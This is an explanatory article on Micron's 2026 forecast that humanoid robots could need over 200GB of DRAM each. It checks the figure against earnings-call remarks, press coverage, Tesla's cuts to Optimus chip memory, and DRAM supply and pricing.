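# Micron's projection that robots could need over 200GB of DRAM each by 2030

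## What Micron said about robots and memory

Micron Technology is one of the three big makers of memory chips, along with Samsung and SK Hynix. On 30 September 2026 its chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, told investors that "physical AI", meaning driverless cars at first and humanoid robots later, should become an important source of demand for memory by the end of the decade. He said that a self-driving car typically holds more than 200 gigabytes (GB) of memory, and that Micron expects humanoid robots to have comparable needs. An ordinary laptop holds about 16GB. The next day, news sites in several languages simplified his statement, reporting that each robot would need over 200GB, and some gave 2030 as the date.

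Mehrotra was speaking on Micron's earnings call, where the company presents its quarterly results to investors. Micron (2026) had announced the date in a press release five weeks earlier. Quarterly revenue was $54.2 billion, up 379% from a year earlier, as AI data center operators competed for scarce memory, and Mehrotra said he could not see when supply would catch up. He discussed physical AI last, in two short paragraphs, after covering Micron's markets in servers, data-center storage, PCs and phones.

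### Memory, storage and driving levels

DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) is a computer's working memory, listed as "RAM" on a laptop's specification sheet. It holds the programs and data that the processor is currently using. A DRAM chip stores each bit as a tiny charge in a capacitor. DRAM is fast, but the charge leaks, so the circuitry has to refresh every bit many times a second, and the data is lost when the machine loses power.

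NAND flash is slower than DRAM and much cheaper per gigabyte. It traps charge in insulated cells, which hold it for years with the power off, so engineers use NAND to store the operating system, maps, recordings, and the files of neural networks that are not running. Much of it is sold as solid-state drives (SSDs). Mehrotra gave a figure of more than 200GB for memory and, separately, several terabytes for storage (a terabyte is a thousand gigabytes). A neural network can be stored cheaply in NAND, but it has to be loaded into DRAM to run at any useful speed, so the DRAM requirement is the expensive one.

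Battery-powered machines mostly use LPDDR, a low-power DRAM developed for phones and now also used in cars, robots and some AI servers. In its robotics marketing, Micron says humanoids need LPDDR5 and LPDDR6, two successive generations, along with fast SSDs, to become commercially viable. The big AI chips in data centers use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is DRAM stacked and placed beside the processor. A robot with 200GB of LPDDR would contain no HBM, but robot makers would still compete with data centers for supply, because both kinds of memory are made from DRAM wafers and the memory makers decide how many wafers go to each.

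Engineers measure a device's memory in gigabytes, but they measure single memory chips, and often the industry's yearly output, in gigabits (Gb). A byte is eight bits, so 200GB is 1,600Gb. One robot would need a hundred 16Gb chips, a common size, but manufacturers stack several chips in a package, so the circuit board would carry far fewer parts.

Mehrotra's comparison also relies on the 0-to-5 driving automation scale from SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers. "Level 2+" is an industry term that does not appear in the standard.

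| Level | Who drives |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | The car steers and controls its speed; the driver watches the road the whole time |
| "2+" | As Level 2, with more capable assistance; the driver is still responsible |
| 3 | The car drives itself in set conditions; the driver must take over on request |
| 4 | The car drives itself within set areas or conditions and needs no human help there |
| 5 | The car drives itself anywhere a person could |

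A robotaxi that carries passengers with nobody at the wheel is a Level 4 vehicle.

"Physical AI" is the industry's name for AI that perceives and acts in the world through a machine. The term covers driverless cars, humanoids (robots of roughly human shape) and other autonomous machines. Memory makers call the amount of memory built into one device its "memory content". A product's total memory demand is its memory content multiplied by the number of units shipped.

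### The statement of 30 September

Satya Kumar, Micron's head of investor relations, said at the start of the call that the company had posted the script of the prepared remarks on its website. That script is the authoritative source for the exact English wording. 鲍 (2026), in *美光电话会*, reported the call in Chinese for the financial news site Wallstreetcn and appended an AI-assisted translation of the remarks. Any English version based on that translation has been translated twice, so it is good for the numbers and the order of the argument but less good for emphasis.

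Part of the Chinese translation can be checked against published English. TechSpot's *Micron says robots will keep RAM prices high* (2026) quotes Micron on "robust demand trends, including new upside requests from customers", and 鲍 has nearly the same phrase in Chinese, with customers continually making additional requests. The news story above the translation is less accurate. It says physical AI will become an important driver of demand by the end of this century, whereas Mehrotra says the end of this decade in the translated remarks. The story also changes "important" to "extremely important" in one place.

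In the translated remarks, Mehrotra calls driverless cars the first major large-scale use of physical AI and expects the trend to spread gradually to humanoids and other autonomous systems. He says these machines need faster and more power-efficient memory and storage because they have to work in real time. Vehicles at Level 4 and above typically have over 200GB of memory and several terabytes of storage, more than ten times as much of each as today's Level 2+ and Level 3 cars. Micron expects humanoid robots to need comparable amounts. With shipments and memory per machine both likely to rise, physical AI should become an important driver of demand by the end of the decade. Several customers are already testing samples of Micron's next products, and the company is investing more in its plans for this market.

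The 200GB figure refers to cars. Mehrotra gave no separate number for robots, and "comparable" could describe a humanoid with 150GB or one with 300GB. Level 4 cars are already on the road and Micron sells memory to the car industry, so his figure for what such a car typically holds is presumably based on designs Micron knows, whereas his claim about humanoids is an expectation about machines whose makers are still working out what they should be able to do.

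Mehrotra said that by about 2030 physical AI would matter to total memory demand, not that a robot would reach 200GB by then. Total demand depends on the number of units sold as well as the memory in each. A humanoid could carry 200GB in 2028 but sell in numbers too small to show in Micron's accounts, or robots could sell in large numbers in 2030 with 64GB each. Since Mehrotra put cars first, his forecast for physical AI could also come true with very few humanoids in use.

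Mehrotra's comparison with Level 4 cars does not cover all robots. A vacuum cleaner that maps a flat, or a factory arm that repeats one weld, does not have to do what such a car does.

Kumar had also read out the standard caution for listed American companies, that forward-looking statements rest on current assumptions and that Micron does not commit to updating them. The caution is relevant here because Micron had already changed its figure for cars once since the spring.

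### What the press made of it

Most readers got the figure second or third hand. The passage circulated on X, where, according to TechRadar's *Fed up of AI eating all the RAM?*, portfolio manager Eric Jhonsa pointed it out. The technology site Wccftech wrote about it on 1 October, and other outlets based their coverage on its article.

TechRadar wrote in its headline that, "come 2030", robots "could gobble up 200GB+ of memory per unit". The headline combines a figure given for cars with a date given for the market and applies both to robots. The summary below it is more accurate, saying that physical AI as a whole could need 200GB or more per unit and that robots will start to strain supply at the end of the decade.

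TechSpot went further and wrote that Micron expects physical AI and humanoid robots to become "even bigger drivers" of demand than AI data centers. Mehrotra's physical-AI passage contains no such comparison. It would also have been a surprising claim, because Micron's data-center revenue had just quadrupled in a year, and data-center SSDs alone brought in nearly $10 billion in the quarter. Accounts of the call would probably have led with a forecast that robots would outgrow that business, but 鲍, who devotes a whole section to physical AI, reports only that it will become an important driver.

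The same article opens by suggesting that humanoids could keep memory demand high "through 2027 and beyond" even if the AI bubble bursts. Micron did say that supply would be tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026, but it did not attribute this to robots, which Mehrotra expected to become significant later. Its passage on physical AI does not mention a bubble. 金融界's *内存高价恐成常态* (2026), an article on a Chinese finance site, repeats the idea in a summary of Wccftech's report.

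金融界 also attributes the 200GB figure to Micron's chief financial officer, Mark Murphy. But Murphy's remarks, as 鲍 reports them, covered revenue, margins, contracts and returning cash to shareholders. In the translation, the physical-AI passage is in Mehrotra's part of the call, and TechSpot also names Mehrotra. The misattribution doesn't affect the figure itself.

*Пузырь ИИ ещё не лопнул, а Micron уже нашла новый рынок сбыта* (MPAK, 2026), published on the Russian site iXBT, gives the figure as "about 200GB", where Mehrotra had said "over", and the date as "in the foreseeable future", where others had 2030. It sensibly adds that the figure must refer to highly autonomous robots with a wide range of abilities, such as AI robots for the home. It then multiplies 200GB by a Morgan Stanley forecast of up to 1.2 million humanoids sold in 2030 to get 240 million gigabytes. The arithmetic is right,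 but it treats a lower bound for cars as an average for robots, and neither Mehrotra nor anyone else at Micron had offered it as one.

All these versions give the right order of magnitude. Micron expects a capable humanoid to carry hundreds of gigabytes of DRAM, compared with tens at most in a present-day car.

### From 300GB in March to 200GB in September

Micron had been comparing robots to cars for at least six months. PC Gamer's *Forget about PCs or LLMs* quotes Mehrotra as saying on the March earnings call that the average car on sale had less than Level 2 capability and contained "approximately 16 GB of DRAM". TweakTown reported from the same call that a Level 4 car would need over 300GB, which is about nineteen times as much.

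Mehrotra said the computer inside a humanoid rivals the one in a high-end Level 4 car, but he did not say how much memory a humanoid would need. The press immediately inferred it from the figure for cars. PC Gamer's headline put both driverless cars and humanoid robots at 300GB per device, while TweakTown wrote more cautiously that future robots could consume similar amounts. Headlines in October, half a year later, made the same inference with 200GB.

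On its June earnings call, Micron (2026) again presented robots and driverless cars as a long-term source of demand. Gasgoo's *A humanoid robot's storage needs match those of ten smart cars* reports the company's estimate that a humanoid needs about ten times as much memory as a Level 2+ car, and attributes the difference to the robot's sensors, onboard AI and motion control. Investors noticed these remarks well before the autumn. *Behind Micron's bet for long memory demand cycles* (Liang, 2026), a commentary in the trade paper Digitimes, read them as a sign that the next period of growth might come from devices that bring AI into the physical world.

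In August, Sumit Sadana, another Micron executive, spoke less precisely of "hundreds of gigabytes" and said that adoption would take time. Mehrotra told CNBC that driverless cars were the first major use of physical AI and that robots and AI-enabled consumer devices would add to demand in the years ahead, according to TechSpot. In September, Micron gave a figure of "over 200GB" for a Level 4 car.

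Micron lowered its minimum figure for cars by a third, from "over 300" GB in March to "over 200" GB in September. The two figures are compatible, since a car with 320GB fits both, but in the September passage Mehrotra didn't mention the earlier figure or explain the new one. The press reports of 1 October do not discuss the change. Micron may have begun to count simpler Level 4 designs, or its customers may have cut the memory in theirs. Either explanation would fit the word "typically", but they would have quite different implications for robots.

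Micron's ratios allow a rough check of the 200GB figure. If an average car below Level 2 has 16GB, a Level 2+ car presumably has somewhat more, because it has more cameras and more computing. Mehrotra said in September that a Level 4 car has over ten times as much as a Level 2+ car. If a Level 4 car had exactly 200GB, a Level 2+ car would need to have between 16GB and 20GB, which is possible but a narrow range. At 300GB, the upper limit rises to 30GB, which leaves more room. The statements are most consistent if 200GB is a minimum and many designs have much more.

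The same calculation for humanoids, using June's ratio of ten to one, gives between 160GB and 300GB. That agrees with "comparable" in September, but the agreement is weak evidence because both statements come from Micron, which sells memory, and both compare the robot with a car. Micron does not appear to have published a calculation behind either 300GB or 200GB, such as a list of the models, sensor data and software that would fill a particular robot's memory.

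## Micron's case for hundreds of gigabytes per robot

Mehrotra never gave investors the whole argument for the robot figure at once, but his remarks in March, June and September 2026 add up to one:

1. A humanoid has to perceive, plan and move in real time, so it needs a powerful computer on board.
2. That computer will be like the one in a Level 4 car.
3. Level 4 cars typically hold over 200GB of DRAM.
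4. Humanoids will therefore need a comparable amount.

In June, Micron told investors that robots need fast, low-power memory for "real-time perception, inference, and control". Inference means running a trained neural network. Gasgoo's editor explained that the work has to happen inside the robot because exchanging data with a distant server is too slow for fine hand movements. A hand closing round a glass has to correct its grip within a few hundredths of a second, and a wireless connection sometimes drops out for longer than that.

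Real-time work also limits how much a designer can save by keeping neural networks in cheap NAND. A good SSD reads about 7GB a second, so a 50GB network would take around seven seconds to load. A robot that uses different networks to understand speech, recognise objects and control its hands can't pause that long each time it switches, so all the networks it may need at short notice have to stay in DRAM.

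A robot with a computer like a car's doesn't necessarily have as much memory as the car, because manufacturers can pair the same processor with different amounts, as laptop makers do. When Micron first compared the two computers in March, Mehrotra said only that a humanoid would need "significant" memory. He first called the amounts comparable in September.

Micron could also point to desktop computers already sold for running AI. In his March remarks on PCs, Mehrotra said that those running AI agents should have at least 32GB, twice as much as the average PC. He also listed Nvidia's DGX Spark and AMD's Ryzen AI Halo, small workstations for running large language models that come with 128GB. He didn't connect these machines with robots, but they make 200GB look less strange. A workstation serves one person who can wait for an answer, while a humanoid might have to run a language model of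 similar size as it watches the room and keeps its balance. But people buy 128GB workstations to run the largest models they can, whereas a company building thousands of robots will look for the smallest model that does the job.

### How much memory Level 4 cars hold

The argument depends heavily on the figure for cars. In his prepared remarks, Mehrotra named no car model, robotaxi operator or onboard computer, so outsiders can't tell which designs he had in mind. Tom's Hardware's *Micron predicts that cars will need 300GB of RAM*, written after the March call, uses the example of Nvidia's Drive Hyperion, a complete driverless-car platform that BYD, Geely, Isuzu and Nissan are adopting. The article doesn't give Hyperion's memory size and says only that an AI system of this kind will probably need a lot of fast memory.

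A reader commenting under that article made a fair point in Micron's favour: the large company that owns a robotaxi has to pay for its memory and would not want to buy more than it needs. So if robotaxis do carry over 200GB, their designers probably have a use for it.

Micron's other statements about cars are hard to reconcile with 200GB. In June the company said that vehicles at Level 2+ and above have over five times the memory and storage of an average vehicle. Applied to March's figure of 16GB for the average car, that gives 80GB for a Level 2+ car. June's ratio of ten to one then gives 800GB for a humanoid, which would be odd to describe as "over 200GB". September's ratio would likewise put a Level 4 car above 800GB.

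The fivefold figure probably doesn't belong in this calculation, because it combines memory with storage and covers every car from Level 2+ upwards, including any Level 4 cars that raise the average. Micron presumably used "average vehicle" to mean a typical car below Level 2+. It can't have meant the average of all this year's cars, because it expects over 20% of them to be Level 2+ or above, and if a fifth of all cars had five times the average amount, the other four-fifths would have none.

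Still, the amount of memory in a Level 2+ car is uncertain. The earlier estimate of 160GB to 300GB for a humanoid holds only if such a car has between 16GB and 30GB. Micron's ratios are too imprecise to independently confirm the 200GB figure.

### How far a humanoid resembles a driverless car

Driverless cars and humanoid robots both use several cameras to work out what is around them, and both have to act on what they see without asking a person first. They have to keep operating safely when they lose their signal, whether the car is in a tunnel or the humanoid is carrying a box down a flight of stairs.

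Level 4 cars also need protection against computer failure, because nobody is at the wheel to take over. Designers commonly add a second computer, with its own memory, that can at least bring the car to a safe stop. A humanoid working near people needs some protection too, but probably less. A car travelling at 30 metres a second covers three metres in a tenth of a second, while a walking robot moves about 15 centimetres. A robot that detects a fault can often stop, put down what it is holding and crouch. It must still avoid falling over, but the programs that keep it balanced are small compared with the networks that interpret a scene. If a large part of a car's 200GB is in its backup computer, a humanoid could do an equally demanding job with much less memory.

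A humanoid's wider range of tasks is a reason to expect it to need more memory than a car. A car only drives, on roads with lanes, signs and rules. People want humanoids to fold laundry, sort parts and follow spoken requests in homes and factories that weren't designed for robots. Gasgoo used this contrast to explain why a humanoid needs ten times the memory of a Level 2+ car. It also mentioned vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. A network that handles many kinds of objects and instructions will generally be larger than one that only drives.

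Gasgoo's other reasons are weaker. It pointed to the hundreds of sensors that measure touch, force and posture in a humanoid, but these produce very little data. Three hundred of them, each sending four bytes a thousand times a second, would produce about 1.2 megabytes a second, while one high-definition colour camera produces nearly 190 before compression. Gasgoo also counted motion logs and data that builds up from day to day, but a robot would keep those in NAND, which is not part of the 200GB. Of its reasons, only the large onboard models could plausibly fill hundreds of gigabytes of DRAM.

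Battery size and price are reasons to expect robots to have less memory than Micron projects. An electric car's battery is big enough to move two tonnes for hundreds of kilometres, so the computer uses a fairly small share of its energy. A humanoid's battery is much smaller, and the power its memory uses shortens the time it can work on a charge. A robotaxi can also earn fares for years, which makes expensive memory easier to justify than in a home robot.

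The car comparison therefore makes it plausible that a humanoid needs more memory than today's ordinary cars, but it can't show whether the amount is 100GB or 300GB. Robot makers' designs are better evidence. 박 (2026), in *메모리 부족에 옵티머스 '다이어트'…AI6 D램 216→144GB*, reported for the Korean news site iNews24 that Tesla had planned 216GB of LPDDR6 for AI6, the next chip for its humanoid Optimus, but cut this to 144GB in October. The original design was very close to Micron's figure, even though Tesla doesn't sell memory.

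### What customers and memory makers are doing

In September, Mehrotra cited as commercial evidence that several physical-AI customers were testing samples of Micron's next products. Chip makers send out samples early so that customers can check whether a part works in their designs. Customers who test samples are interested, but they haven't promised to buy anything, and their tests are little evidence of how many gigabytes the finished machines will have. Mehrotra didn't say how many of these customers make robots. Most may be carmakers, since he called cars the first large use of physical AI.

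Signed contracts are stronger evidence, and the car industry is well ahead of robotics in signing them. By June Micron had signed 16 strategic customer agreements, multi-year contracts that require customers to pay for agreed volumes even if they don't take them. Seven were with very large or medium-sized customers, and nine with smaller customers in the car industry. Car contracts generally run for three years, against five for most of the others, so a car contract signed in 2026 would generally end before 2030. Micron did not mention any robot makers among these customers in June. That may be changing. In November 박 reported that robot companies, carmakers and phone makers were now asking memory makers for long-term supply contracts. An industry source told 박 that they wanted to secure their supply while memory makers concentrated on more profitable server products.

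The memory makers are also developing products for these machines. In March, Micron said it had shipped samples of a new LPDDR5 chip built to automotive standards. By October it was working on a memory architecture for humanoid robots, according to Hsiao (2026) in the Digitimes article *Micron develops robot memory as Samsung, SK Hynix target physical AI*. Hsiao reported that Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix are all working on memory designs and storage products for robots and driverless cars, and described their shared problem as processing sensor data within the limits of a battery.

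One way to make a robot's battery last longer could be to do some of the computing inside the memory, because moving data between a memory chip and a processor uses a lot of energy. Samsung showed a chip of this kind, LPDDR5X-PIM (PIM stands for "processing in memory"), at the SEDEX semiconductor show in Seoul this autumn. It is a low-power memory for AI in general, but it would suit a robot.

Fitting 200GB into a robot's body should not be difficult. Micron has already sent customers samples of a single server module with 256GB of low-power DRAM, and 박 reports that SK Hynix is mass-producing a 192GB module for Nvidia's Vera Rubin servers. Either one holds roughly as much as Micron expects in a humanoid. But robot makers are competing for this type of memory with data centers, which will pay more for it. All three memory makers are preparing for robots while focusing mainly on servers. In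 June, Gasgoo similarly described robot memory as a matter of strategic positioning for now, with shipments still too small to affect supply and demand.

### Musk's claim about the long run

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, went much further than Micron. On 27 October he wrote on X that robots' memory needs "will exceed everything else on Earth", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Robot RAM Needs 'Will Exceed Everything Else on Earth'* (2026). He was responding to the market research firm Counterpoint, which expects the average humanoid to have 39GB of DRAM in 2030, up from 19GB now. The Chinese news portal 凤凰网's *马斯克预判：人形机器人DRAM需求 或超过地球上所有应用* (2026) reports that he dismissed the forecast as absurd. He argued that changing the physical world requires machines that are physically present in it.

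Musk's claim that robots would be the largest source of demand for computing applies only to Earth, and he gave no date for it. He added that superintelligence would need far more computing than robots, but that nearly all of it would eventually take place in deep space. This assumes that the largest data centers will leave the planet. Even if they do, they will still need memory chips, which Micron would presumably want to sell.

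He also assumed that manufacturers will build enormous numbers of robots. Shay Boloor, chief market strategist at Futurum Equities, gave the example of Tesla making ten million Optimus robots a year with 72GB each, which would require 720 million gigabytes. 凤凰网 puts the world's yearly DRAM output at about 45 billion gigabytes, so Boloor's robots would take 1.6% of it. The same article concludes that demand on this scale would strain supply far more than AI data centers do today, but its own numbers contradict this. With 200GB each, ten million robots would take about 4.4%. To use all of today's output, manufacturers would have to build 225 million such robots a year, more than twice the number of cars sold worldwide.

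金融界 reports that Musk aims to deliver the first Optimus robots to customers around the end of 2027, and that Tesla's production line in Fremont, California, needs at least another year to reach 20,000 robots a week, or about a million a year. That is a tenth of the number in Boloor's example.

Mehrotra's long-term forecasts were also ambitious but more limited, because they don't require robots to overtake data centers. In March he spoke of a "20-year growth vector" in robotics and said he expected robots to become one of the largest product categories in technology. In June he said a cycle of demand would begin late this decade and last several decades.

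### What the speakers stand to gain

Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix all benefit when customers expect memory to stay scarce. A carmaker that fears a long shortage is more willing to accept a high price and sign a multiyear contract. Micron's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making its products, reached 87% in the September quarter, according to 鲍. By then, customers had committed $32 billion to secure their contracts, mostly in cash deposits.

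Musk's interests are mixed. He gains if investors expect Tesla to sell huge numbers of robots, but Tesla also has to buy memory for them, and buyers don't normally want their suppliers to expect demand to rise sharply.

Micron's argument could still be right. Anyone who takes apart a Level 4 car's computer can check how much memory it has. Micron also sells to the companies designing these machines and sees some of their plans years before the public does. If it had wanted only the most impressive number, it could have kept the 300GB it gave in March. Micron would also lose money if it overestimated demand and built too many factories, but it is building them mainly for data centers, so its spending is weak evidence of its confidence in robots.

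In June, Mehrotra told investors that average DRAM per server was growing a little more slowly than expected because customers short of memory preferred to build more servers with less in each. He did not raise this possibility for robots, though a robot maker facing the same shortage could also choose to build more robots with less memory in each.

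## The case for less memory: Tesla's cuts and the price of DRAM

On 1 October 2026, the day after Micron's call, Musk announced that the next two chips for Tesla's Optimus robot would have much less memory than planned, so that the company could build more robots at a lower cost. He expected the robots to work almost as well. His reasons make up most of the case against Micron's figure. Robot makers may be able to manage with less than 200GB, and during the shortage they may be unable to get or afford that much.

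### How Tesla changed its chips

Musk was replying to an X post by a user called DirtyTesLa, who had combined Micron's figure with Musk's view that robots will one day outnumber people. Ten billion robots with 200GB each would need 2 trillion gigabytes, about 44 years of the world's current DRAM output.

Musk reposted this and announced memory cuts to two Tesla chips, according to *马斯克：为推进Optimus机器人量产，特斯拉AI5芯片内存用量砍半* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家). AI5 would go from 144GB of LPDDR5 to 72GB, and its successor, AI6, from 216GB of LPDDR6 to 144GB. IT Home attributed the cuts to Micron's forecast, but the forecast probably only prompted Musk to announce them. His stated reasons were that Tesla had to secure enough memory to mass-produce Optimus and wanted to lower its cost.

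The next day Musk raised AI5 to 96GB. He explained that at 72GB, Tesla would have been the only company using the lowest-density version of LPDDR5, according to cnBeta's *马斯克先将特斯拉AI5芯片内存砍半 随后又上调至96GB* (2026). Wccftech's *Tesla AI5 AI Chip Taped Out, Elon Musk Shares First Pictures* describes a photograph of an early AI5 with 12 SK Hynix DRAM packages around the processor. If the production version also has 12, 144GB would mean 12GB per package, 96GB would mean 8GB and 72GB would mean 6GB. A memory maker has little reason to keep making a 6GB package for a single customer during a shortage. So Tesla ended up with a third more memory than it had just said it needed, because its suppliers' other customers were using denser chips.

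Tesla's cars run on AI4, a computer with two chips and 16GB of memory for each. Electrek (2026) reported in April that Tesla planned to upgrade this to 32GB per chip, or 64GB per car. On 22 November Musk wrote, in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Tesla's AI4 computer now costs twice as much* (2026), that memory and storage prices had doubled the cost of making AI4. He also said the upgraded chip, by then called AI4.5, would have 24GB instead of 32GB because memory was so expensive, as reported in IT之家's *特斯拉AI4.5芯片有望明年推出，马斯克称内存太贵，从32GB降到24GB* (2026).

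About ten days later, The Information's *Tesla Cancels AI Chip for Vehicles* reported that Musk had abandoned AI4.5, citing two people familiar with the matter. The reported explanation, summarised in Faisal's *Tesla Scraps AI4.5 Self-Driving Chip as Memory Squeeze Bites* (2026), is that Tesla switched the chip to LPDDR5X to save energy, and it then couldn't move data fast enough. Tesla has not confirmed this. Its cars will stay on AI4 for now. According to IT之家's *消息称因内存带宽问题，特斯拉取消AI4.5车载AI芯片* (2026), Tesla is studying the changes needed to use AI5 or AI6 in cars.

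| Chip | Intended use | Memory planned per chip | Latest figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI4 | Cars on sale now | 16GB | 16GB |
| AI4.5 | Cars | 32GB | 24GB, then reportedly cancelled |
| AI5 | Optimus and data centers | 144GB | 96GB (briefly 72GB) |
| AI6 | Optimus and data centers | 216GB | 144GB |

All the figures for AI5 and AI6 come from Musk's posts, and Tesla hasn't published a specification for either chip. Musk changed one of the figures overnight, so they may change again.

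### Whether Optimus will miss the memory

Musk said the effect on Optimus would be "negligible" because memory bandwidth, the speed at which the processor can read its memory, is more likely to limit the robot than capacity. A robot that has to react many times a second needs a neural network small enough for its processor to read in the time each reaction allows, so some of a very large memory might go unused. Tesla says it kept the bandwidth as planned. This is feasible because bandwidth depends on the number and speed of the connections to the memory packages, and an 8GB package can have the same connections as a 12GB one.

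The car chip gives this argument some support. Faisal writes that when Musk first described the AI4 upgrade, he promised roughly twice the memory but only about 10% more bandwidth. A processor would therefore need nearly twice as long to read a full 32GB as it had needed for 16GB. In November Musk said that Tesla would have struggled to use all 32GB for this reason, and if The Information's sources are right, the limited bandwidth then ended the project. But AI4.5 was a different chip from AI5, so we can't infer from its problems how much of AI5's original 144GB would have gone unused.

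"Negligible" is so far a judgment made during design. As 박 notes, nobody can check it until Tesla is making AI6 and Optimus in quantity. Samsung began trial production of AI5 in Texas in September, and volume production is planned for 2027 for AI5 and 2028 for AI6, according to *特斯拉砍掉AI4.5项目，对内存芯片厂商是利好还是利空？* (出行白皮书, 2026), a Chinese commentary that relies on Korean press reports for these dates.

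If Tesla can remove a third of the memory with almost no loss of performance, a likely reason it planned for so much is that it wanted room for larger neural networks in later years. Memory was probably cheap enough at the time that the spare capacity didn't matter much. In that case, Musk could be right that less memory is enough for the software Optimus will run at launch, but it could be too little for what Tesla will want to run on the same robots in 2031. Manufacturers solder LPDDR to the circuit board, so an owner can't add more later.

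Tesla has already had this problem with its cars. For years it told buyers that HW3, the computer before AI4, would be enough for unsupervised driving. On the April call, Musk said HW3 "simply does not have the capability", Electrek reported. Memory may not have been the only thing HW3 lacked, but this is a reason to be cautious when Tesla says a smaller computer will be enough.

Tesla now believes that AI4, which has 32GB in total, is enough for unsupervised driving. If Tesla is right, one of the best-known driverless-car programmes needs less than a sixth of Micron's figure for a Level 4 car. Tesla's cars may be unusual because they rely on cameras, without the laser scanners that most robotaxi companies use. But if Level 4 cars need anywhere from 32GB to over 200GB, a robot with what Micron calls "comparable" memory could also need any amount in that range.

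### One chip or two

Musk gave his figures per chip. He has said that AI5 would have nine times as much memory as AI4, and nine times the 16GB on each AI4 chip is the 144GB that Tesla first planned. A robot's total memory therefore depends on how many chips it carries, and Tesla doesn't seem to have said how many Optimus will have.

박 assumes one chip per robot and describes the cut as reducing each robot's memory. On that assumption, the first mass-produced Optimus will have 96GB, about half of what Micron expects, and a later model with AI6 will have 144GB. But Tesla puts two chips in its cars. According to cnBeta, Musk has also discussed using AI5 chips singly and in pairs, comparing one chip with Nvidia's Hopper generation of data-center processors and a pair with the newer Blackwell. An Optimus with two AI5 chips would have 192GB, and one with two AI6 chips would have 288GB, well above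 Micron's figure even after the cuts.

A single chip seems more likely, at least at first, because Tesla wants to save memory, money and battery power, and a second chip would use more of all three. If Tesla did add a second chip purely as a backup, much of its memory would probably hold copies of the networks on the first.

The same uncertainty affects the strongest point in Micron's favour, Tesla's original plan to give AI6 216GB. That matches Micron's figure only if a robot carries one chip, and Tesla designed AI5 and AI6 for data centers as well as for Optimus. Servers can use all the memory they are given, so some of the 216GB may have been meant for them. The plan shows that Tesla was willing to put more than 200GB next to a chip that would go into robots, but not that a robot needed that much.

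It is also unclear whether the cut will last. Tesla reduced the memory because it was scarce and expensive, and both conditions could change by 2030. Musk's overnight change to AI5 suggests that going back to larger packages would be fairly easy. But Tesla's engineers will now spend years making their software fit into 96GB or 144GB, and if they succeed, the company may see no reason to pay for more when prices fall.

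Tesla's cut from 216GB to 144GB per robot also reduces Micron's sales only if something other than memory supply, such as the number of customers who want a robot, limits how many Tesla builds. If memory supply is the limit, Tesla will buy all the memory it can get either way, and the amount needed for a million robots at 216GB will be enough for 1.5 million at 144GB.

### Why LPDDR is hard to get

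Phones and tablets used to take most of the world's LPDDR. Data center operators now want it too, because each site has a limited power supply, and memory that uses less power leaves more for other servers. 박 reports that Samsung has built a server module called SOCAMM2 out of LPDDR5X. SK Hynix's 192GB module for Nvidia's servers holds as much memory as two robots with 96GB each, and an operator may buy thousands at a time.

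Few robot companies could outbid such customers. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm that tracks memory prices, expects the big cloud companies to spend 98% more on equipment and buildings in 2026 than in 2025, and another 50% more in 2027. Its *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) puts memory at 47% of that spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. These figures imply that the cloud companies' memory bill will more than double in 2027, while their spending on other equipment and buildings falls by about 9%. Much of the increase comes from higher prices, which the cloud companies are evidently prepared to pay.

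Phone makers are producing fewer phones because of the cost of memory, but this hasn't left more LPDDR for robots so far. 蘇 (2026), in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲*, reports TrendForce's finding that phone makers' allocations remain tight despite the lower output, because memory makers keep moving production capacity to servers.

Large buyers are in the same position. In September Apple reportedly accepted sharply higher prices from Samsung for early 2027 (Li, 2026, *Apple reportedly accepts Samsung's 1Q27 memory hike*), days after limiting the price increase on its iPhone 18 Pro to $100. Tesla was better off than most. In July Musk thanked Micron for supplying it on reasonable terms (TechNews, 2026, *SpaceXAI 同步受惠？*), but ten weeks later he was cutting the memory in Optimus. Either Micron's allocation was too small for the number of robots Tesla hopes to build, or memory is still expensive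 in 2026 even on reasonable terms. A robot start-up without Tesla's standing would presumably get less memory and pay more for it.

### What the memory in a robot would cost

Robot makers negotiate LPDDR prices privately, so the best available guide is the average price of all DRAM. Counterpoint put worldwide DRAM revenue at nearly $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. The industry ships 45 billion gigabytes a year, or about 11 billion a quarter, so the average price is about $18 per gigabyte.

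Prices have risen since then. TrendForce forecast that prices for conventional DRAM, which excludes HBM, would rise 10–15% in the fourth quarter, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). Samsung reportedly raised its DRAM prices by about 20% overall, with HBM and server memory rising most, according to TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Raises 4Q DRAM Prices by Around 20% QoQ* (2026). For late 2026, $20 per gigabyte is therefore a reasonable round figure.

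This estimate could easily be wrong by 25% in either direction. The annual output figure comes from a post on X, and the average includes HBM, which costs more than LPDDR. TrendForce expects HBM4, the newest kind, to sell for $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, or $24 to $44 per gigabyte, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). But HBM is a small part of total output by volume. If it made up a tenth of output and sold for $30 per gigabyte, the remaining DRAM would still have averaged more than $16 per gigabyte in the third quarter.

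Counterpoint's revenue figure was up 369% from the third quarter of 2025, while shipments had grown only about 4%. The average price of the memory was therefore about four and a half times the year-earlier price of roughly $4 per gigabyte.

Musk has said he wants the Optimus robot to sell for $20,000 to $30,000 once Tesla makes it in large numbers. Some humanoids already sell for around $20,000. 1X opened orders for Neo, its home humanoid, at that price in October 2025, and China's Unitree launched its smaller G1 at $16,000 in 2024.

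| Memory per robot | Cost in autumn 2025 | Cost in late 2026 | Share of a $20,000 robot, late 2026 | Share of a $30,000 robot, late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 96GB | $380 | $1,920 | 10% | 6% |
| 144GB | $580 | $2,880 | 14% | 10% |
| 200GB | $800 | $4,000 | 20% | 13% |

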